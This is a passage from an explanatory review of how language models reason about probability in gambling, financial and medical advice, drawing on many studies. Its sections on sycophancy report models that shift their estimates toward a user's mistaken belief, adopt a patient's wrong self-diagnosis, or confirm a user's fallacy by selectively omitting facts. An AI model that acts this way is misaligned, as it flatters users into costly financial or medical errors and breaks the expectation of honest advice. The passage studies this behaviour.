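GPT-4.1 seems to have learned little about which machine it was playing. On a scale from 0 to 100, it rated the fairness of the 50% machine at 60 on average and that of the 35% machine at 54. When it played the poor character, its risk ratings hardly changed over 50 rounds. These self-reported ratings may be a poor guide to what influenced its bets, but they show no sign of steady learning from losses.

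### Newer models

No published experiment seems to have repeated either slot-machine study with a model from 2026. The newest models that Lee and colleagues tested, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, date from 2025, and both are smaller versions of their makers' main models at the time. Their bankruptcy rates don't show what a current assistant would do.

The closest recent evidence is encouraging but covers only single decisions. GPT-5.2 nearly always turned down gambles worth less than a sure sum, and GPT-5.5 with reasoning always acted on a probability when the prompt included one. A model that correctly declines a losing bet once should keep declining it, unless a record of losses or a target in the prompt changes its choice. Older models did worst under those conditions, and current models have not been tested under them.

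## Advising people who already hold a fallacy

Suppose the gambler who lost six bets on red tells a chatbot that a win is due and asks how much to stake on the next spin. The model might itself commit the gambler's fallacy and put the chance of red above 48.6%. It might also give the right probability when asked neutrally, but agree with a user who says a win is due. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means shifting an answer towards what the user appears to believe or want, beyond what the user's evidence justifies. The two faults need separate tests. For example, the models that went bankrupt in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* had no user telling them that a win was due.

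### Possible replies to the gambler

The model can correct the belief that red has become more likely. The probability of red has not changed and the bet still loses money on average, so the best stake is zero.

A model can also give general advice, such as never staking more than 5% of one's money, without addressing a gambler's belief that a win is due. Nothing in that reply is false, but the gambler still holds the belief and now has a plan for the next bet.

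The model can instead base its advice on the user's false belief. Under Kelly's rule, a bettor stakes 2p − 1 of their money on an even-money bet, where p is the chance of winning. If the model uses the user's belief that red now has a 60% chance, the stake is 20%. With the true probability it is −2.7%, which means not betting. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so a user who checked it would find no mistake.

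*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) scores replies to fallacious reasoning from 0, for explaining the flaw and offering a corrected view, to 100, for enthusiastic approval. A reply that approves with a little hedging scores 75 because it doesn't mention the flaw. Advice such as "stake 5%, but play responsibly" is therefore much closer on this scale to endorsing the fallacy than to correcting it.

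### When a user's opinion counts as evidence

A model is sometimes right to move towards the user's view. Under Bayes' rule, a user's claim should make the model more confident in it only if people are more likely to make that claim when it is true. Gamblers say that a win is due after losing streaks even on fair wheels, so this claim has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should not affect the model's answer. A log of 5,000 spins in which red came up 55% of the time would be strong evidence of a faulty wheel, so the model should then revise its answer.

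Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tried to separate justified shifts from sycophantic ones. They asked each model for the probability of an outcome under three conditions. In one, the prompt contained no opinion. In another, it added that a named person believed the outcome would happen, and in the last, "I" replaced the person's name. The stranger's opinion serves as a control, so any further shift when the opinion becomes the user's counts as sycophancy. The researchers measure it in log odds:

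user effect = log[p(user) / (1 − p(user))] − log[p(other) / (1 − p(other))].

Suppose a model gives red a 50% chance when a stranger thinks a win is due, and 55% when the gambler thinks so. The user effect is ln(0.55/0.45) − ln(0.50/0.50), or about 0.20.

The tasks were to forecast how a conversation would end, judge whether an action was moral, and judge whether it would be acceptable in a given country. The last column of the table shows how the user effect would change an estimate of 50%.

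| Model | Effect of another person's opinion | Further effect if the opinion is the user's | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 59% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 52% |

Without the stranger's opinion as a control, GPT-4o-mini's whole shift would have looked like sycophancy, but most of it also occurred when the opinion was a stranger's. The control is imperfect when the user knows more than a stranger would. A patient, for example, may know things about their symptoms that justify part of the user effect. At the roulette table, neither opinion carries any information, so both shifts would be mistakes.

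Like Vitali and Banaji in their experiment about a doctor and a nurse, Atwell and colleagues measured how far each model's stated posterior was from the one implied by its other estimates. Even with no opinion in the prompt, the root-mean-square gap was 20 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, 27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 45 for Mistral 7B. Adding the user's opinion changed the gap by at most 6 points, and sometimes reduced it. The gap usually grew where the model's estimate was already too high and shrank where it was too low, which is nearly unavoidable when something pushes an estimate upwards. A sycophantic shift can therefore make an answer more accurate by accident, and a test that measures only accuracy would miss it.

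The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 1B further on the posteriors that best fitted its own estimates. The user effect fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the effect of another person's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66. After this training, it mattered less whose opinion the model was given, but its estimates still moved a long way towards that opinion.

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) comes closer to the gambler's case because it uses probability exercises with known answers. In one version, the prompt suggested a wrong number that a typical human bias would produce. The experiment also tested wrong justifications taken from models' earlier mistakes. Every model tested lost accuracy, and strong performance without suggestions protected models only weakly. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best performers without suggestions but were highly vulnerable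 to the model-written justifications, while Gemini 3 Flash was the most resistant. Current models can therefore calculate a probability correctly on their own and still give a worse answer when a user proposes a wrong one.

### Patients with a wrong self-diagnosis

Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, measured the same problem over a whole conversation. They used 1,273 multiple-choice cases in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o-mini played the patient through three rounds of conversation with the model under test, which then picked one of four answers. In the standard version, the patient described the case fully. In the biased version, the patient was convinced of a plausible wrong answer, stressed whatever fitted it and played down the rest. The standard version gives the model's baseline error rate,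 and the drop in accuracy from the standard to the biased version measures the effect of the patient's belief.

| Model | Accuracy, standard patient | Accuracy, biased patient | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 22.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 19.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 39.0 |
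| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 25.8 |

Each question had three wrong answers, so if the errors had been random, a third of them would have matched the patient's belief. The actual share ranged from 46.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 81.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Across all consultations, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the patient's wrong diagnosis about 61% of the time, and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 16%.

Changing the prompt helped little. An instruction to consider all relevant medical aspects raised accuracy by 2.5 to 5.5 points. A warning to look for bias in what the patient said changed accuracy by −2.5 to +7.8 points. Asking the models to separate facts from opinions step by step made four of the six worse. Lowering the temperature didn't help.

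An early reasoning model, o1-mini, lost only about 2 points of accuracy, falling from 87.2% to 85.1%. Zuo and colleagues therefore had the other models talk to the patient and gave o1-mini the transcript for the final diagnosis. With biased patients, this raised accuracy from 25.0% to 63.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo's conversations, but slightly lowered it for GPT-4o's. Even when o1-mini made every diagnosis, accuracy was 5 to 15 points lower with biased patients than with standard ones. So some of the accuracy seems to be lost during the conversation, perhaps because the model asks about the wrong things, and better reasoning at the end cannot fully make up for it.

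All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the simulated patient never doubted its diagnosis. The researchers call the setup a stress test that may overstate the effect of ordinary patients, who are often less certain. An unshakeable belief in one diagnosis is also broader than base-rate neglect, so the losses don't measure how models respond to that fallacy.

### Correcting financial misconceptions

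*Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) provides the best evidence that a model can reduce such errors. It reports three preregistered experiments with GPT-4o and American adults who worked full-time. Participants rated their agreement with ten common misconceptions from −100 to 100, without knowing they were misconceptions. One was that actively managed funds tend to earn higher returns. Some involved predicting markets from past performance, which is close to the hot-hand fallacy about a fund. Each participant then explained why they found their highest-rated statement convincing. In the chatbot groups, this explanation opened the conversation.

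In the first experiment, GPT-4o was prompted to persuade each person of the opposite of the fallacy and was given arguments from finance professors. Each person also discussed a neutral statement with the model, such as that cats are better pets than dogs. Agreement with the fallacy fell by about 30 points more than agreement with the neutral statement, or about 18 points more after adjusting for how strongly people had agreed at the start. On average, participants ended up unsure rather than convinced of the opposite. The change was still present at least ten days later among the 114 people who returned, but 59% of those in the follow-up comparison did not return.

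The second experiment compared four groups, with 721 people in total after exclusions.

| Activity | Change in agreement relative to the unrelated task | Share who moved at least 5 points further towards the misconception |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated task | – | 10.8% |
| Writing down one's own reasons | +0.8 | 19.6% |
| Discussion with a neutral model | +2.4 | 27.6% |
| Conversation with a persuading model | −49.1 | 8.3% |

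Ross and colleagues conclude that a model must intend to correct a misconception, and that discussion without this aim can entrench it. The entrenchment result is a serious concern for designers of financial chatbots, but it does not show what an ordinary assistant would do, because the prompt required neutrality. Intent was not the only difference between the groups, since the persuading model also had the professors' arguments and, according to the researchers, was the only one to hold a conversation of several turns. The researchers excluded 24% of the persuasion group, mostly for sending too few relevant messages, compared with 1% to 5% of the other groups. If the people who lost interest were harder to persuade, the 49-point figure is an overestimate.

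GPT-4o might not have corrected the misconceptions without being told that they were wrong. When the researchers asked it five times how much it agreed with each one, it agreed with several on average, and some of its ratings varied between agreement and disagreement.

An explanation can also fail because it is too simple. In the third experiment, agreement fell by 54 points when the model matched its language to the participant's financial knowledge and by about 67 when it pitched its language well above that level, a difference that chance could explain. When it pitched its language well below that level, agreement fell by only 26 points, and participants rated the model as less competent. These comparisons are less secure than the main result because only 44% of the matched group remained after exclusions, compared with 71% and 80% of the other two groups. The outcome in all three experiments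 was a rating, so it is unclear whether anyone invested differently afterwards.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) offers an explanation of how a conversation can strengthen a mistaken belief without any false statements. It treats sycophancy as biased selection of the facts a user sees. In its experiment, default models had about the same effect as models following an explicit strategy of confirming the user's ideas. A model could truthfully tell the gambler that every losing streak ends and that seven losses in a row happen less than 1% of the time, but omit that, after six losses, the chance of a seventh is still 51.4%.

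### Condemning a correct use of base rates

An adviser can make the opposite mistake and object when a user is right. Vitali and Banaji also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge someone who had used a base rate. They repeated a 2019 experiment on people, with 840 conversations per model.

Each conversation began with a man and a woman who worked for an airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant. At first, Claude put the chance that the man was the pilot at 93% on average and GPT-4o at 87%, compared with 77% for people. The models were then told that one of the two had spoken to air traffic control, and they updated their estimates. After some unrelated trivia, they were told about a man and a woman who had both performed surgery. "Person X" said the man was more likely to be a doctor, and the models rated this statement from 1 to 7 for how fair, just, accurate and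 intelligent it was.

People's median ratings were 3 or 4, depending on the quality being rated. GPT-4o's were 2 and Claude's were 1. Vitali and Banaji call this Bayesian hypocrisy because the models gave low ratings to someone for reasoning that the models had just used.

In a preliminary experiment, the models also divided imaginary money. Claude gave nothing to a Person X who thought the man was more likely to be a doctor, and 15 cents to one who thought both people were equally likely to be doctors. GPT-4o gave them 14 and 15 cents respectively.

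One could reply that these ratings concern fairness rather than arithmetic. Someone can accept that most pilots are men and still think it wrong to judge two surgeons by their sex, or suspect that a person who does so is prejudiced. Vitali and Banaji answer that the same model had favoured a man in the same conversation, so its outputs conflict whatever produced them. Fairness also does not easily explain the other ratings, in which Claude gave the lowest possible score for accuracy in 99.6% of conversations and for intelligence in 96.3%.

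The models' own estimates are a better defence. In the hospital experiment, they nearly always put the share of nurses who perform surgery at 0%. If that were true, anyone who performed surgery would certainly be the doctor, man or woman, and Person X would be wrong. The base rate matters only if some nurses perform surgery. Suppose instead that surgery is 3.3 times as likely for a doctor as for a nurse, which is close to the median among people who did not answer 0%. If the man starts with a 70% chance of being the doctor, learning that he performed surgery raises his chance to 89%, while learning the same about the woman raises hers from 30% to only 59%, so Person X would be right. In a preliminary experiment, both models always answered that the man and the woman were equally likely to be doctors, which fits their estimates.

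This defence works less well for another preliminary experiment, in which Person X judged a man who had carved a pig more likely to be a butcher than a woman who had also carved one. Plenty of people who aren't butchers carve pigs, so the base rate still matters. Both models condemned Person X for this judgement and for similar ones about firefighters and construction workers, while people disapproved less than they did when the job was doctor. But the models had not estimated any probabilities in that experiment, so it cannot show that they contradicted themselves. The results are still relevant to advice, because many medical base rates differ by sex, and a model that objects to every such comparison could talk a user out of a correct calculation.

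### Whether people rely on the advice

Good advice helps only if people recognise it. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) studied this with 46 people in Britain and two diagnostic tools, which were simple classifiers rather than language models. Participants read that in Europe colds are extremely common, influenza is common and dengue is very rare. They then diagnosed 120 imaginary patients from vague symptoms. For each patient, they gave an answer, saw a tool's advice and answered again. One tool was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease, and the other on far too many cases of dengue. The researchers selected the cases so that both tools were right exactly half the time.

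When participants' first answers were wrong and the advice was right, they switched to the advice 55% of the time with the balanced tool but only 12% with the skewed one. When their first answers were right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answers 58% of the time with the balanced tool and 75% with the skewed one. The researchers suggest that participants noticed the skewed tool's pattern and stopped trusting it. Participants also knew that dengue was rare, so refusing to diagnose it may have been a sensible use of the base rate.

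The skewed tool's advice still raised their odds of choosing dengue over a cold by more than half, while the balanced tool's advice lowered those odds by about a fifth. Over many cases, even before seeing the advice, people chose dengue more often with the skewed tool and less often with the balanced one.

Von Felten and colleagues interpret this to mean that biased advice worsened base-rate neglect and balanced advice reduced it. They saw little neglect of dengue's rarity before any advice, but their estimates imply that participants were already choosing dengue for about a quarter of the patients, which is a lot for a disease with six locally acquired cases in Europe. The study did not compare participants by how much they neglected base rates, so it cannot show whether the fallacy itself makes someone more likely to reject good advice.

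## Financial advice and the extrapolation of past returns

Someone who asks whether to buy a fund that has risen five years in a row needs a forecast, and the prompt can't include the true odds because nobody knows them. When models from 2024 and 2025 forecast stock returns from a list of past returns, they relied heavily on the most recent ones, which predicted later returns poorly. Some newer models did better in simulated markets. They started from what an asset was worth and followed the price trend only when other traders did.

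### From streaks to persistence

A basketball shot either goes in or misses, but an investment return can be large or small, and part of an unusually high one may carry over into the next period. In finance, the hot-hand fallacy therefore usually takes the form of over-extrapolation, which means forecasting as if recent movements in a series were more persistent than they are. A simple model of such a series is

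x(t) = m + ρ × [x(t − 1) − m] + noise,

where m is the long-run mean and ρ, the persistence, is the share of the last deviation from the mean that carries over. If ρ is 0, each value is independent of the one before. If ρ is 1, the whole deviation carries over, and the best forecast is simply the latest value.

Suppose the latest value is 10 above the mean. If the true persistence is 0.2, the best forecast for the next period is 2 above the mean, but someone who believes the persistence is 0.6 will forecast 6 above it. For the period after that, the best forecast is 0.4 above the mean, and this person will forecast 3.6. They are right to expect above-average values in both periods and wrong only about how far above average those values will be.

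### Forecasting an artificial series

In an experiment published in 2023 by the economist Hassan Afrouzi and colleagues, people who forecast series of this kind overestimated the persistence, most of all when it was low. Bini and colleagues gave the task to the six models in their study that could read images, all from 2024 or earlier. Each model saw a chart of 40 past values, was told only that they came from a stable random process, and forecast the next two. It then saw one more value and forecast again, for five rounds. The researchers used 100 series at each of six levels of persistence from 0 to 1.

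When forecasting the next period, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro treated the series as about as persistent as it was. The models the researchers class as smaller, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, overestimated its persistence in the same pattern as people. This fits the researchers' conjecture about their questionnaire, that scale helps models with statistical questions. But a small model would produce a similar result if it could read only the end of the line on the chart and forecast roughly the same value again.

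The large models also overestimated persistence when they forecast five periods ahead, but this may be less serious than it sounds, because a tiny error in such a distant forecast can look like a large error in persistence. With a true persistence of 0.2, a deviation of 10 from the mean shrinks to almost nothing after five periods. A forecast just 0.1 above the mean would imply a persistence of 0.4, because 0.4 to the fifth power is about 0.01.

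Telling the large models the formula behind the series, but not the value of ρ, made even their forecasts for the next period more biased. The same information had made no difference to people's forecasts.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, repeated the task with Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, using numbers instead of charts. They compared two forecasts of the same value made one period apart. Forecasters who overreact to news tend to overshoot when they raise a forecast. For every point Qwen raised its forecast, the outcome fell short of the new forecast by an extra 0.46 points when the persistence was 0, and by an extra 0.26 points when it was 1.

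Random errors in the forecasts would also produce such a shortfall. With no persistence, two unrelated random guesses with the same spread would give 0.5. The spread of Qwen's forecasts is clearer evidence of a mistake. With no persistence, every forecast should have equalled the mean, but the forecasts had a standard deviation of 19, nearly as large as the series' 20. The prompt may have contributed, because it asked for the change from the latest value, and a model that always answered "no change" would have treated pure noise as fully persistent.

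### Investing from a stock chart

In an experiment published in 2022, Bose and colleagues showed people a chart of a stock's price over a year and asked them to split 1,000 units of money between the stock and a safe bank account for the next 12 months. People invested more in the stock when the days that stood out on the chart had good returns. To measure this, the researchers averaged the stock's daily returns, giving more weight to days that an algorithm predicted would draw the eye.

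Bini and colleagues showed the same six models charts of 1,000 American stocks from 2017, four times each. Eye-catching returns in the charts affected the large models' investments more than the small models', although for GPT-4 one of the two measures showed no clear difference. The large models therefore looked more human than the small ones on this task, though they had looked less human on the forecasting task. The researchers treat this attraction to eye-catching returns as a preference, which, under their conjecture, would come from training on human ratings.

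The amounts invested, like the stakes at the slot machine, can't show whether this behavior reflects a preference or a belief. It could be over-extrapolation only if the model expects the price to keep rising, and finding that out requires asking the model for a forecast.

### Forecasts of real stock returns

Chen, Green and colleagues (2024), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, gave GPT-4o the last 12 weekly returns of ten unnamed stocks at a time and asked it to rank the stocks by expected return in the following week. The stocks came from about 1,300 contests on Forcerank, a website where people had made the same kind of ranking.

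Both people and GPT-4o favoured stocks that had recently done well. GPT-4o's rankings weighted the latest week's return more than ten times as heavily as the previous week's, and people's rankings weighted it about three times as heavily. The stocks' returns tended to reverse in the short run, so the part of the rankings based on past returns favoured stocks that went on to do worse on average. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4o, because people could also use news about the companies. But GPT-4o could have ranked recent losers higher, and research on short-term reversals had been in print for decades.

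The pattern also appeared when GPT-4o received price charts instead of numbers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another 2024 model, weighted past returns much as GPT-4o did when forecasting the direction of the whole US market.

The researchers also gave GPT-4o up to ten years of a stock's monthly returns and asked what return it expected in the next month. Over about 10,000 cases, its forecasts averaged 2.2%, while the past returns in the prompts averaged 1.4% and the actual outcomes averaged 1.1%. Fewer than one forecast in 200 was negative. This excessive optimism is a different error from over-extrapolation, since a forecaster can be too optimistic about every stock without favouring recent winners.

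GPT-4o was better at judging risk. It also gave a low and a high figure for each stock, with a stated 10% chance that the return would fall below the low one and a 10% chance that it would exceed the high one. If these probabilities matched the actual frequencies, 80% of the returns would fall between the two figures, and 76.9% did. In an earlier survey, company executives' 80% ranges contained the outcome only 36% of the time, but they were forecasting the whole market, not single stocks from a supplied history. Copying the 10th and 90th percentiles of the past returns would have captured 79.0%, slightly more than GPT-4o did.

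Gao and colleagues ran a similar test on Qwen3-32B with companies in the S&P 500 index from 2016 to 2024. They gave the model 12 monthly returns without names or dates, and it forecast the next one. The table shows how much a stock's forecast changed if its latest monthly return was 10 percentage points higher, with its earlier returns held fixed.

| | Change in next month's return, in percentage points |
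|---|---|
| Actual returns | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | +3.9 |
| Told to be a "sophisticated rational investor" | +4.3 |
| Warned about extrapolation | +2.3 |
| After further training on actual returns | −1.2 |

A detailed warning removed less than half of the error, and telling the model to be rational slightly increased it. Further training on returns from 2001 to 2011, which cost a few hundred dollars, made the model forecast lower returns for recent winners, but it predicted a stronger reversal than occurred in the test years. Its average forecast also rose from 1.1%, which matched the actual average, to 2.9%, so it would have given worse figures than before to someone choosing between stocks and a savings account.

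### The cost of one portfolio choice

Suppose a client has $10,000 split equally between two similar stocks, A and B. Last month A returned 10 percentage points more than B, and their earlier returns were the same. The client asks whether to move everything into A.

Qwen's forecasts imply that A will beat B by 3.9 points next month, so moving $5,000 from B to A should earn an extra $197. The actual pattern implies that A will do 0.5 points worse than B, so the move would lose $24 on average. If the client followed such advice every month for a year, with a similar gap between the stocks each time, the expected loss would be nearly $300 before trading costs and taxes. All of this is belief loss, as the term was used for the screening decision, because moving the money would be sensible if the forecast were right.

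The $24 gain is uncertain because the reversal in the data was weak and could be close to zero, but the added risk is more certain. Monthly returns in the sample had a standard deviation of 8.9%, or $890 on $10,000 in one stock. If the two stocks have a correlation of 0.3, splitting the money between them reduces this to about $720. By putting it all in one stock, the client would take nearly a quarter more risk for a gain that probably does not exist.

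### When following a trend is correct

A forecast that a trend will continue can be correct. In 1993, Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Sheridan Titman showed that, over the following months, US stocks with the best returns in the previous three to twelve months beat those with the worst. This pattern, which investors call momentum, can exist alongside reversals from one week or month to the next, so the right forecast depends on the horizon. It also depends on the period, as Gao and colleagues' sample shows no sign of momentum at any of the delays they report. To show over-extrapolation, a study has to compare a model's forecasts with actual returns, as Gao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both do.

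Trends can also continue because people expect them to. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, had groups of six model-driven agents forecast the price of an asset for 50 rounds. The asset paid an average dividend of 3 per round and the interest rate was 5%, so it was worth 3/0.05 = 60. The forecasts themselves set the price:

price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05.

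If all six agents forecast 60, the price is 60. If they all forecast 100, the price is about 98, and anyone who had instead predicted 60 for that round would have earned nothing, even though the asset is worth 60.

The researchers tested 15 models, each in markets with copies of itself. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash kept the price at or very near 60. Four others, including OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o3-mini, produced a bubble every time, with the price above 300 for at least three rounds in a row. Groups of people had produced such bubbles in five of six markets. Qwen3-14B produced bubbles with reasoning mode on but not with it off.

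When the researchers put one GPT-5 Mini or Gemini 3 Flash agent in a market with five Qwen3-14B agents, the agent first forecast 60 and then switched to following the trend, which was a reasonable response to the others' behavior. Gemini adapted better, earning an average of 536 points per round out of a possible 1,300, compared with GPT-5 Mini's 320. A test that counted every forecast of a continuing trend as an error would have penalized both models for adapting.

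In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) had agents trade as well as forecast, using 14 models, several of them from 2024. The asset was always worth 14. After a 10% price rise, the agents forecast returns about 1 percentage point higher for the current round and 6 points higher over the next ten rounds. Some continuation may have been reasonable in a market full of trend-followers, but over a longer horizon the price also has more time to return to 14. The agents acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors usually do, so their forecasting errors were more likely to lead to bad trades.

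The typical gap between price and value was about 11 in markets run entirely by Llama 3.1 70B, but about 0.2 in those run entirely by the newer Llama 3.3 70B. With differences this large, an average across models is a poor guide to any particular adviser.

Models can also favor a reversal of past returns over their continuation when they read arguments instead of figures. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, gave six models opposing arguments about 427 well-known stocks, one based on momentum and the other on the contrarian view that recent losers will recover. Both arguments predicted price changes of the same size, and the two views recommended buying equally often. All six models chose the contrarian side more often, four of them by a statistically significant margin.

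This is consistent with the forecasting results, because choosing between two written arguments is a different task from extending a series. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the arguments and may have made the contrarian ones more convincing. The largest gap, 68 percentage points for Qwen3-235B, was barely statistically significant, so it probably rests on very few decisions. Still, a model that sounds sceptical of trends in conversation could extrapolate from a table of returns that a client pastes in.

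### Advice that rests on a few client traits

Financial advice can be poor even if every forecast behind it is sound. Ross and Lo (*One Size Fits None*, 2026) had GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 recommend portfolios for 1,000 invented clients, who differed in age, income, savings, debts, investment horizon and other traits. They then fitted simple statistical models that predicted each recommendation from the client's traits, and measured how much each trait contributed to the prediction.

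The client's stated risk tolerance supplied 88% of the predictive weight for the share of money in stocks with GPT-4o, and 55% with the full GPT-5.4. Ross and Lo call this heuristic collapse, in which a decision that should depend on many factors comes to depend on one or a few. When the models had to search the web first, these figures fell to 81% and 51%, but the figure for GPT-5.4 Mini rose from 54% to 63%.

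Heuristic collapse concerns how a model weighs a client's traits, not how it estimates probabilities. Suppose an self-described aggressive investor needs the money for a house in two years. A model could correctly estimate the chance of a loss over that period and still recommend stocks because it gave too little weight to the deadline. The study found that traits other than risk tolerance mattered surprisingly little, but it had no correct portfolio for comparison, so it can't show how much weight risk tolerance should have.

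Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI, On a Dial*, found that Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Scout favoured buying when the arguments for and against a stock were evenly balanced. This lean towards buying is not a probability error, and whether it is a fault depends partly on what the investor wants.

Broad tests of chatbots' answers about money do not isolate probability errors. Bisaha (2026), in *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?*, reports that experts think AI can get the fundamentals of personal finance right but may struggle with nuanced questions. A wrong answer to a nuanced question may come from an outdated tax rule, a detail the client left out or a misjudged chance of loss, and an overall accuracy score does not distinguish these causes.

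## Medical advice and the prevalence of disease

In medicine, unlike finance, researchers have measured many of the odds an adviser needs, including how common a disease is among patients with certain symptoms and how often a test is wrong. Language models have mostly done well on questions that supply these figures. When a question describes a patient instead, models have often started from the wrong probability or misjudged the test. Many models from 2026 also gave one striking detail more weight than the rest of the case when they answered without reasoning.

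In medicine, the pre-test probability is the chance that a patient has a disease, estimated before testing. It is the base rate among similar patients, so it already reflects the patient's age and symptoms. Updating it with the test result gives the post-test probability, or posterior.

### Clinicians' estimates before and after a test

In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021), Morgan, Pineles and colleagues surveyed 553 American practitioners, a little over half of them doctors still in training. The researchers described four patients and asked how likely each was to have a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. A panel of physicians worked out reference ranges for these probabilities from published studies.

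One patient was a 35-year-old smoker with a fever, a productive cough and worsening shortness of breath. The practitioners' median estimate of her chance of pneumonia was 80%, against a reference range of 25–42%. It rose to 95% after a positive chest X-ray (reference 46–65%) and fell to 50% after a negative one (10–19%). Almost all the practitioners would have prescribed antibiotics after the positive X-ray, and 73% would have even after the negative one. Treating at a low probability can be sensible if a missed pneumonia is much worse than a needless prescription, so the estimates are clearer evidence of error than the prescriptions.

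The practitioners overestimated the pre-test probability for all four patients, and they also misjudged how much some test results should change their estimates. Dividing a practitioner's post-test odds by their pre-test odds gives the likelihood ratio they implicitly used. The median ratio was 9 for a positive urine culture, which matches the research. It was 21 for a positive exercise stress test, but the research supports only 2.0 to 2.7.

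They did no better on a textbook question that supplied all the figures. The question described a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that detects every case but also flags 5% of healthy people. Their median answer for the chance that a person who tests positive has the disease was 95%, but the correct answer is 2%.

### GPT-4 and o1-preview on the same cases

Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 each of these five cases 100 times in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. The table gives median estimates for the four patients, in percent.

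| Disease and test | Stage | Reference | Clinicians | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | Before | 25–42 | 80 | 72 | 70 |
| | Positive | 46–65 | 95 | 95 | 94.9 |
| | Negative | 10–19 | 50 | 25 | 28.5 |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | Before | 0.2–0.3 | 5 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| | Positive | 3–9 | 50 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| Cardiac ischaemia, stress test | Before | 1–4.4 | 10 | 2.5 | 5 |
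| | Positive | 2–11 | 70 | 68.7 | 10.9 |
| Urinary infection, urine culture | Before | 0–1 | 20 | 25.6 | 15 |
| | Positive | 0–8.3 | 80 | 90 | 90 |

On the textbook question, GPT-4's median answer was the correct 2%. Its results on the patient cases were mixed. Before the test and after a negative result, its average error was smaller than the clinicians' in every case, partly because its answers varied less. In the urinary case, for example, GPT-4's median pre-test estimate was further from the reference range than the clinicians' median, but some clinicians were so far off that their average error was larger.

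In the urinary case, a man had foul-smelling urine but no pain. He had bacteria in his urine without the symptoms of an infection, and a positive culture does not show that he had one. Rodman and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 accepted the question's framing of the case as a possible infection, while some clinicians recognized that the framing was misleading.

In the stress-test case, GPT-4 gave the positive result too much weight. Its pre-test estimate of 2.5% was within the reference range, but it raised the estimate to 68.7% after the positive result, which implies that the result multiplied the odds by about 86. The correct multiplier would have given a probability of 5% to 6%. The median answers from o1-preview imply a multiplier of 2.3, which is about right. The later journal version, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026),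 singles out this case as a substantial improvement but describes o1-preview's overall advantage over GPT-4 as modest.

### A correct update from a wrong start

GPT-4's 72% for pneumonia would have misled a patient even if the model had read the X-ray perfectly. In published studies, a positive X-ray multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 2.57. Starting from 72%, the correct update is

0.72 / 0.28 × 2.57 ≈ 6.6,

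which is a probability of 87%. Starting from the reference range instead gives 46% to 65%.

An error in the pre-test estimate can offset an error in the update. A negative X-ray multiplies the odds by about 0.33, which should have lowered GPT-4's estimate from 72% to 46%. GPT-4 gave the negative result too much weight and answered 25%, which was much closer to the reference range. In the mammogram case, its pre-test estimate was about five times too high, and a correct update would have produced 16% to 32%. GPT-4 gave the positive mammogram too little weight and answered 7.8%, which is inside the reference range and would pass a test that scored only the final probability.

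### Pre-test risk in a 2026 model

For some diseases, doctors estimate the pre-test probability with a published score, such as the revised Geneva score for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. A patient over 65 (1 point) who has had a clot before (3), is coughing up blood (2) and has a heart rate of 95 or more (5) scores 11 points, which is the threshold for high risk.

Heston and Hwang (2026), in *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the score's components without naming the score and asked how many points each should be worth. The model returned the published values all 20 times. The researchers then described each of the 384 possible patients, again without naming the score, and asked for a one-word rating of low, intermediate or high risk.

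The model's ratings agreed with the score for 63% of patients when the prompt listed only the findings that were present, with a note that all others were absent. Agreement fell to 42% when the prompt listed every finding as present or absent, although the facts were the same. The model rated 24% of patients with high-risk scores as low risk with this longer wording, compared with 1.4% with the shorter wording. Adding a risk factor lowered the rating in 2% to 3% of comparisons, though it should never have done so.

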